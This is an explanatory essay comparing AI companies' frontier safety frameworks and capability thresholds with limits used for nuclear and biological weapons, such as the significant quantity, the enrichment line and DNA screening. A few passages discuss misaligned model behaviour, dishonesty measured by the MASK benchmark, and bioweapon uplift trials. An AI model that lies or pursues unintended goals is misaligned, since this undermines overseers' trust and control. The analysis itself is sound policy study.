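# Setting risk tolerance for frontier AI evaluations without clear red lines, compared with nuclear and biological weapons thresholds

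## What a risk tolerance is, and what AI companies state instead

A risk tolerance states how much risk is acceptable. A complete one specifies a harm of a given size, a period of time, and the highest acceptable probability of that harm over the period. The idea comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It has spread to AI because a few companies build frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some of the abilities that make these models useful to a biologist or a programmer would also help someone who wants to kill many people.

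Most of what developers and governments know about such abilities comes from evaluations, which are tests or studies of what a model can do, or tends to do, used as evidence about risk. Some are inexpensive, such as a few hundred questions about laboratory work that a computer asks and marks. Others take weeks and need human experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes both kinds. Before release, the company runs automated tests that measure proxies for danger, with performance levels set in advance, and then adds slower evidence such as probing by specialists and studies by outside organisations. Testers also have to draw out a model's abilities, since it may do far better with software tools and extra computing time than without them. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers add such aids to assess the systems that people are likely to build with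 the model.

An evaluation describes a model, whereas risk combines the probability and severity of harm in the world. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. A 1-in-100 chance per year of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-a-million chance per year of 10 million deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year. Few people would find these two risks equally acceptable, so a useful tolerance states both probability and severity.

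### One harm in three kinds of statement

Suppose the harm is an epidemic that someone deliberately starts with a model's help. A company or a government could commit itself in three different ways. The figures here are invented.

A risk tolerance limits the chance of a harmful outcome. For example, it might require that the chance of the model's misuse causing an epidemic with more than a million deaths not exceed 1 in 100,000 over one year. The developer can choose how to keep the chance that low, whether by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting who can use it or withholding it. No test can measure this chance directly, so someone has to estimate it with a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from the AI model's ability to the harm, with a probability or a size at each step.

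A capability threshold ties a required action to a level of ability. For example, once a model can guide a person with an undergraduate biology degree through making and releasing a known pathogen, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model. The threshold is a stand-in for risk, and developers like it because they can test an ability more easily than they can estimate the chance of an epidemic.

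A red line is a limit, fixed in advance, that nobody may cross in exchange for benefits elsewhere. For example, a developer might commit never to release a model that gives the public this kind of help, whatever the benefits.

A model can cross a capability threshold without exceeding the risk tolerance, because good safeguards may keep the chance of an epidemic below 1 in 100,000. A model just short of the threshold could still be too risky if it has no safeguards and hundreds of millions of people use it. A tolerance becomes a red line only if its holder refuses to relax it for any gain. A red line doesn't have to be a bright line, which is a threshold whose crossing can be settled by observation, with little room for judgement. The red line about the epidemic is firm but not bright, because people will disagree about what counts as help.

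Anyone who states a tolerance also has to say which kind of risk it covers. Absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, without subtracting what other models or tools already make possible. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the internet or competitors' models. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. A risk can be both absolute and residual. For example, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations.

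The choice between absolute and marginal risk can decide whether a model meets the limit. Suppose a model with all its safeguards gives its users a 10-in-100,000 chance per year of causing the epidemic, and the same people would have had a 9-in-100,000 chance with a competitor's model. The absolute risk is ten times the limit in the example, but the marginal risk is 1 in 100,000, which just meets it. A related term, uplift, means how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Uplift alone does not measure risk, which also depends on how many people would attempt the task and what would happen if they succeeded.

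### The Seoul commitments

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies are meant to keep the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level". Anthropic published the first one that September. It paired capability levels with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

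At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to name the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Until then, this had been one company's experiment. Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step towards common standards. Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

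The word "intolerable" asks for a tolerance. What the companies mostly wrote down was capability thresholds.

### What the companies' frameworks state

Anthropic's policy is the longest-running of these documents. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. At the lower one, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. The tolerance depends entirely on the word "significantly", which the policy does not quantify. The higher threshold, for novel weapons, specifies how severe the consequences would be (comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse) but not what probability of them is tolerable.

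The policy's threshold for automated AI research does include numbers. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's contribution and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's worked example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in all, so a year at double speed brings about an 81-fold gain. These numbers measure the cost and speed of research, not harm, and applying them still requires judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a share-offering document of 10 November 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The system card for its newest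 model, dated one day earlier, had put that model below the threshold, with the caveat that the assessment was uncertain.

Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, which it introduced in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk". The August 2026 report came close to a calculation. According to a LessWrong commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic defined an expected total harm from misaligned behaviour (behaviour in pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), split it by kind of misalignment, and wrote each part as a product of three factors. Anthropic then rated the factors in words. It rated one "high", because it had already seen examples, and most of the others "low" or "very low". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the overall grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings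 moved from "very low" to "low" after a series of cybersecurity incidents.

The direction of that change is informative, but its size is unknown, and multiplying factors described only in words adds to the uncertainty. Three factors rated "low" multiply to 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 1 in 10, but to 1 in a million if it means 1 in 100. A reader cannot tell which of these Anthropic has in mind, or whether either would be too high.

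OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, counts as severe any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework gives no probability above which it would refuse to release a model. Residual risk must fall "within acceptable levels", but the framework quantifies neither those levels nor the safety margins. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

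Google DeepMind uses capability thresholds almost entirely in place of a risk tolerance. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. If a model does reach one, the company must judge that its safeguards have brought the residual risk to "an acceptable level". At the more serious capability levels, it must support that judgement with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The framework lists what goes into the judgement, including the strength of the safeguards, the scale of release and the record of past incidents, but does not define an acceptable level. Google DeepMind explains that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments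 will often involve some subjective analysis.

The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. A model is rated critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe and the company cannot mitigate the risk. These criteria do not include any probability.

xAI went furthest towards a hard number, with an odd result. A LessWrong post called *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's 2025 criterion for releasing a system as far as misalignment is concerned: a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies. Anybody with the test can check this, so it is close to a bright line. But what it measures is the share of test cases in which the model is dishonest, and the post objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The objection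 seems right as far as the number goes. A rate of 49% would pass and a rate of 51% would fail, and neither figure says anything about the chance of a catastrophe unless a risk model connects the two. xAI (2025) again promised quantitative thresholds in the version of 31 December. In the version of June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts the behaviours it tests into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. All of these are properties of a model.

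The biological thresholds are the easiest to compare across companies, because three of them describe nearly the same danger.

| Framework and threshold | Whom the model would help | Compared with | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | No baseline given | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
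| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 | Creation of known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

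The baselines in the third column are fixed. OpenAI's tier 2 always uses a 2021 baseline, so a model does not fall below the tier when a competitor releases something equally capable. This makes these thresholds stricter than a comparison with other models on the market. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" is the closest to the wording of a risk tolerance, because expected harm includes a probability, but a reader would still need to know how much expected harm counts as severe.

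The missing figure matters most when a company changes its policy. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the second group unilaterally. It makes a serious argument that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Because the old commitment didn't put a number on "acceptable levels", nobody outside the company can work out how much more risk the new one permits.

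### How outside graders score the frameworks

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, along with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

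Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues attribute these low scores to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that the companies don't tie to a measurable condition, either in numbers or in prose. A company could therefore have scored higher by describing in checkable terms what it would refuse to accept, even without giving a probability.

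It is harder to say how much blame the companies deserve for their low scores, which Stelling and colleagues grant may be natural in a field this young. They also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Its lowest score in the four categories would be 39%, for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances. It would score 75% on governance. A company can copy a better audit function from another company or industry, but it has much less to copy when it wants a well-founded risk tolerance for a frontier AI model.

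Stelling and colleagues give two reasons to press for a stated risk tolerance anyway. A company without one still has a tolerance implicit in the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders cannot easily examine an unwritten limit. A written tolerance also lets outsiders see whether the company later weakens its standards. The grading measures whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, and the scoring involves judgement. It also predates the 2026 versions of several frameworks, though these have changed little on this point, since neither Anthropic's July text nor Google DeepMind's April text states an acceptable probability of harm.

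The other well-known grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is broader and bears less directly on tolerance. Its reviewers grade companies across six domains, and the published framework is only part of what they assess. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of external testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. OpenAI's lead suggests that it tests widely, but a company can do that without having decided what result would be too bad to accept.

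### The steps in setting a tolerance

Many people look first to nuclear and biological weapons for a firm limit. It helps to understand what kinds of limits govern those weapons, and why AI evaluations don't produce the same kind, before borrowing one. Someone then chooses how much risk to accept for a specific harm over a specific period, and evaluators and risk modellers turn that level into thresholds that a test can detect. Whoever decides on release has to weigh both the harms that models already cause and larger, less certain future harms, and needs a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Finally, someone who does not profit from the release has to be able to check the decision.

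## What kinds of lines govern nuclear and biological weapons

Only some of the rules governing nuclear and biological weapons set clear limits. One is as clear as a calendar date, while another depends on what a scientist intends. The best-known number in the field, eight kilograms of plutonium, is not a prohibition.

Four tests help sort these rules: whether the line has a unit, so that someone can say how far a country or laboratory is from it; whether an outsider can observe a crossing; whether the parties agree where the line lies; and whether crossing it has consequences. A unit and an observable crossing make a line bright, but it may not restrain anyone without agreement and consequences.

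### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting civilian material to weapons. It plans these inspections, which it calls safeguards, around a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines this as roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium with a lower share of that isotope.

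The glossary distinguishes the significant quantity from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. A critical mass depends on the material's purity, density, shape and surroundings. The significant quantity is a planning figure that allows for material lost in processing. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often wrongly describe it as the minimum a weapon needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Physics limits the range of sensible values, and officials choose a figure within it.

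Cost affects where the IAEA sets its "significant quantity" for plutonium. Moore estimates that halving the figure would require inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of funds. Any proposal to change it therefore becomes a political dispute among member states. Moore worries that if a weapon needs less than a significant quantity, a country could divert enough to build one in an amount that inspections aren't designed to catch.

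A country breaks a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities, by diverting nuclear material. The IAEA glossary defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to prove what a government meant to do. The definition sets no minimum amount. Nor does a country break the agreement just by acquiring eight kilograms of plutonium, which is one significant quantity. Japan stores more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand significant quantities, and remains in good standing with the agency.

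Inspectors detect diversion only with some probability. Measurements at a plant that handles powders and liquids never balance exactly, so inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is a measurement error or a real loss of material. The IAEA sets targets such as a probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Like a risk tolerance, such a target specifies a size, a period and a probability. But it covers the chance of detecting a violation, whereas regulators' limits for reactor accidents cover the chance of the harm itself.

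### The 20% line for uranium

Uranium counts as highly enriched when uranium-235 makes up at least 20% of it. *Title 22, §6324* of the U.S. Code uses the same figure. There are good physical reasons to draw a line somewhere. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared country would need one to three weeks to turn compounds of highly enriched uranium into weapon components, compared with three to twelve months for uranium below 20%.

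Uranium does not change abruptly at 20% enrichment, however. At exactly 20%, 125 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. At 19.9%, it contains 24.9 kilograms of uranium-235, but for inspection purposes it counts as only a third of a significant quantity, because below 20% a significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

The figures date from the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, according to an article by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists that Moore quotes. In the article, Lyman questions how safe uranium just below the line is, now that companies want to use it as reactor fuel. The IAEA said the 2001 edition of the glossary had no legal status and was not a basis for ruling on problems of definition, so the glossary can't settle that question. The 20% line works because regulators and inspectors use the same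 number, and any lab with a sample and the right instrument can tell whether the uranium is above or below it.

### The 1967 date, and states that stop short of a weapon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses a cutoff date to define nuclear-weapon states. A state qualifies if it had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon "or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. China, which tested a bomb in 1964, meets the definition, but India, which held its first test in 1974, does not. India called that test a peaceful explosion, but the treaty's definition makes no exception for peaceful devices.

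Applying this rule takes no judgement, and it affects which inspections a state must accept. The five states that qualify (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. Treaty members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and inspectors there cover only specified items, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. But the date has no basis in physics, since a bomb from 1968 is no more dangerous than one from 1966, and the five permitted states own most of the world's warheads.

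The treaty prohibits every other party from manufacturing or acquiring a nuclear explosive, but it does not say when manufacture begins. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators in 1968 that a country would break the treaty by building a prototype, but not by enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme. He said that facts indicating the purpose was a bomb would count as evidence of a violation.

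Iran shows how far a country can go within that uncertainty. In mid-2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, equal to nine or ten significant quantities. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment. When the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations that June, it cited Iran's failure to explain undeclared material and activities, not its enrichment level. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed later that month. Both governments acted on their own view of how close Iran was to a bomb, which no inspection threshold had defined.

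The treaty system also has a gap for submarines. A country without nuclear weapons may use nuclear material in naval reactors and, by arrangement with the IAEA, the usual safeguards do not apply while the material is used this way. The country must promise not to make a weapon from it.

### The zero-yield rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets the line with the firmest basis in physics. Its first article bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). The treaty does not define an explosion, but Rusten explains in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026) that negotiators agreed the ban covers every "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction".

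In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction is subcritical and dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one in the next generation, and it is supercritical and grows if each leads to more than one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's "zero yield" line is at this physical transition. The name is slightly misleading, since countries may still run subcritical experiments with nuclear material. The United States had conducted 34 of them since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). An earlier agreement, from 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but negotiators could just as well have chosen 100 or 200.

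Experts have long argued over whether Russia interprets the rule the same way. Arms Control Wonk's *CTBT Scope Note* (2009) found the evidence for a different Russian definition unconvincing, but since 2019 the US State Department has stated in reports that Russia conducted experiments above zero yield.

Detecting a violation is harder than defining one. The treaty's organisation runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which measure tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The organisation's head, Floyd (2026), said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Rudaw reported that he is "way less confident" about explosions between zero and 500 tonnes. A country could therefore break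 the rule with a test in that range without the network being able to show it.

A dispute that began in February 2026 falls within that band. The United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 and muffling it inside a large underground chamber. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Nuclear Testing* that, according to an American official, a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that looked like a single explosion, not an earthquake or mining. China called the charge an outright lie. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, which many readers could have taken to clear China. Eleven days later, a fuller statement said that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from these data alone. Rusten adds that both were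 more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the old test site.

To settle such a question, Rusten proposes neutron monitors at the site, which can show whether an experiment started a self-sustaining reaction. The treaty also provides for inspections, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that a 179th country had ratified, but this did not reduce the number missing. The United States is meanwhile trying other ways to verify what happens at test sites. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads. The following week, *US and China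 discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States had also pressed China for such visits.

Until the test ban treaty takes effect, the major powers refrain from testing largely because of voluntary moratoria, and the main consequence of a test is that others may follow. President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, though the energy secretary soon said this did not mean explosive tests. According to Space War, a senior American official later told reporters that "equal basis" referred to a standard set by China and Russia, and that the United States would not stay at "an intolerable disadvantage". The UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that any new test could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An accusation that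 nobody can verify may therefore weaken the rule almost as much as a proven violation. The American argument resembles Anthropic's argument for no longer holding back alone.

### The biological convention's purpose test

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no counterpart to the significant quantity. Under Article I, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It names no pathogens and sets no amounts, so whether a vial is lawful can depend on whether it is kept for vaccine work or for a weapons programme.

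There are good reasons for the biological weapons ban to depend on purpose. Microbes multiply, so a small sample today is a poor guide to how much a laboratory could have next month. Hospitals, vaccine makers and defence researchers all need dangerous agents for legitimate work. A ban based on purpose also covers agents unknown in 1972, including engineered ones, without an amendment to the treaty.

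The Biological Weapons Convention draws its line at purpose, so someone has to establish intent. Quantity can serve as evidence. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of a material for growing bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. This undercut Iraq's claim that the imports were for medical use, and in 1995 it admitted to a weapons programme. But those inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war. The convention has no inspectorate of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. When anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

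A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons programme. The United States and Ukraine replied that these were public health laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to investigate, while three members voted against it and ten abstained. Everyone involved accepted Article I, but no one could determine from its wording what the laboratories were for.

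### Lists of agents and biosafety levels

Governments have supplemented the convention with rules that are easier to check. Lists of controlled agents are the simplest. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before possessing any of several dozen named pathogens and toxins, and unauthorised possession can be a crime. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, keeps a separate list for export licences.

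A laboratory can usually identify an agent, and the agent is either on the list or not. For certain toxins, the American rules also set a limit in milligrams and exempt researchers who hold less. A limit by weight works for toxins because, unlike living microbes, they don't reproduce.

A list's weakness is that it covers only what officials have thought to add. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not a select agent, but in 2021 regulators added certain laboratory hybrids of that virus and the 2003 SARS virus. A list also treats an agent's name as a proxy for danger, although altering a few genes can make a listed pathogen harmless or an unlisted one more dangerous. To account for the harmless cases, regulators exempt some weakened strains one at a time.

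Biosafety levels set how carefully people must work with an agent. They run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola virus that can kill and have few treatments. Each level combines work practices, safety equipment and building features. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has the airlocks and filters of level 4. Deciding which level an experiment needs is harder, because it depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. The usual American manual treats that choice as a risk assessment, and the World Health Organization moved away from the four fixed levels in its 2020 manual for the same reason. Biosafety levels were designed to prevent accidents and infections, and a weapons programme could comply with all of them. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its first policy loosely on the American system.

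### The 2026 ban on dangerous pathogen research

In July 2026, the United States banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent new properties that make it more dangerous. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy and describes the change as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The Select Agent Program remains in force. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

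To meet the definition, research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects or recreating an extinct agent. It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

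None of these phrases has a number attached. A scientist might draw the line for "non-trivial" at 1 in 50 and a reviewer at 1 in 1,000. The policy handles such disagreements through procedure. Scientists must attest in writing whether their project meets the definition, their institution must review possible cases, and a single independent federal board then makes a recommendation. The board may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no danger. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

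The ban is worded as a red line, since the policy describes research that should not go ahead "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition says that some of the work will help produce vaccines and treatments, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. The weighing that a red line is supposed to rule out therefore happens earlier, when someone decides whether the research meets the definition.

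Researchers dispute where the line should be. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes how the line moved from a limited list of pathogens to the consequences of the work. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the restricted kinds of experiments also help scientists predict how viruses will evolve and develop vaccines against them, and the American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks. Experts raised similar concerns in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). A sharper definition would not remove the trade-off between limiting dangerous research and preparing for outbreaks.

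The ban also covers only federally funded research, and officials acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require new laws. It exempts purely computational work unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, though an interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous experiments continues until those rules and the review process are in place.

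### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for sequences of concern, which are stretches that belong to dangerous agents or contribute to disease or toxicity. They need a minimum length below which they don't have to check, and this is the one part of biosecurity with a number that resembles an enrichment level. The 2024 US screening framework initially set the minimum at 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and was to lower it to 50 in October 2026.

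A minimum length for screening DNA orders is easy to measure, but neither 200 nor 50 nucleotides marks the point where a sequence becomes dangerous. A shorter minimum closes gaps that a determined buyer could exploit, but it also produces more false alarms because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with their dangerous relatives. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* supports lowering the minimum to 50 and having companies share information to catch buyers who split an order between them.

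Besides setting a length, someone also has to decide which sequences are of concern. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework started from regulated agents and asked companies to try to cover other sequences known to contribute to disease. A wider definition of sequences of concern was due on 13 October 2026.

These plans have stalled. The American rules began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and became a condition of federal research funding under a 2023 executive order. Another order overrode them in mid-2025 and left the next steps uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In September 2026, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, was still promising a revised or replacement version on its web page for the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

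The funding condition only ever covered federally funded buyers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argued that Congress should clarify its support for extending the duty to other buyers. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A company can check an order against the limit in a fraction of a second, but the United States has not decided what the limit is or who must follow it.

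### The lines compared

| Line | Is there a unit? | Can an outsider observe a crossing? | Is the line agreed? | Does a consequence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Kilograms | Largely, within measurement error | Yes, for IAEA inspections; the US energy department uses a lower plutonium figure | More inspection, but no penalty for holding the material |
| 20% enrichment | Share of uranium-235 | Yes, with a sample | Widely, as a definition | Stricter inspection, but no ban |
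| Zero yield | Growth of the chain reaction | Above about 500 tonnes of TNT; unreliably below | Mostly, but the treaty is not in force | Nothing automatic; others may resume testing |
| 1967 cut-off | Calendar date | Yes | Among treaty members | It fixes a state's legal duties |
| Biological convention, Article I | None | Seldom, because purpose decides | In wording, but often not in application | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto |
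| Agent lists | None for most agents; milligrams for some toxins | Usually, by identifying the agent | Within each system; lists differ | Licensing and criminal penalties |
| Biosafety levels | Four ranked levels | For buildings and practices; the right level takes judgement | Broadly, with national differences | Depends on national law and funders |
| US ban on dangerous pathogen research | None | Only through expert judgement | Researchers dispute it | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |
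| DNA screening length | Nucleotides | Length yes; concern takes judgement | No settled US figure in 2026 | A funding condition, under revision |

The 1967 date does best on the four tests but is the worst measure of danger. Although Article I of the biological convention directly addresses what people fear, the deliberate use of disease, it is among the hardest lines to apply. Zero yield is unusual in having both a physical basis and a close connection to weapons development, but small violations still can't be detected from a distance.

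Most of the usable numbers are compromises. Nuclear inspectors can work with a 20% enrichment threshold because governments adopted the same convention decades ago and pay people to take measurements. A screening threshold of 50 or 200 nucleotides could work equally well under the same conditions. Neither number marks the exact point where danger begins, and neither needs to, provided that the people who rely on it remember this.

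Consequences for crossing a line are most dependable where one authority controls something the violator needs, such as a laboratory licence or a research grant. Between governments, they depend on who is accusing whom. The Security Council's permanent members can veto any action against themselves, and the states whose nuclear tests would matter most have helped keep the test ban's inspectors from starting work.

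## Why AI evaluations do not yield such lines

The four tests can be applied to the threshold that most AI companies share. Several of them promise stronger safeguards once a model can give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. That ability has no unit, so nobody can say how far a model is from the line. Outsiders can seldom observe a crossing, because the most informative tests use versions of the model without safeguards, and developers share those with few people. The companies also disagree about where the line is, since they measure a model's help against different baselines. Each company has promised to impose most of the consequences on itself, in a document it can rewrite.

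Governments could agree on red lines for AI and on the consequences of crossing them if they wanted to. It is much harder to find a unit for defining those lines and a way to observe when one has been crossed.

### Scores without a unit

Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, which is the same amount in every laboratory, a score on an AI test depends on the test. It is the share of a particular set of questions that the model answers correctly, and it falls if someone swaps in harder ones. For a more meaningful measure, evaluators often measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

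Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people with Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

The 63% score fell short of the 70% needed to reach the threshold, but its margin of 13 points either way includes 70%. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. Because no score can exceed 100%, the maximum uplift is 4 times if the control group scores 25% and 20 times if it scores 5%. A score of 70% with the model would be an uplift of 2.8 times in the first case and 14 times in the second.

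Results also depend on what the comparison group receives. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices a range of biology problems to solve on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% without access to AI models and over 17% with it. On one long virology task, however, the two groups scored about the same (0.53 with AI and 0.58 without). The researchers suspect this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, which left little for the models to add.

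### Proxies that models soon pass

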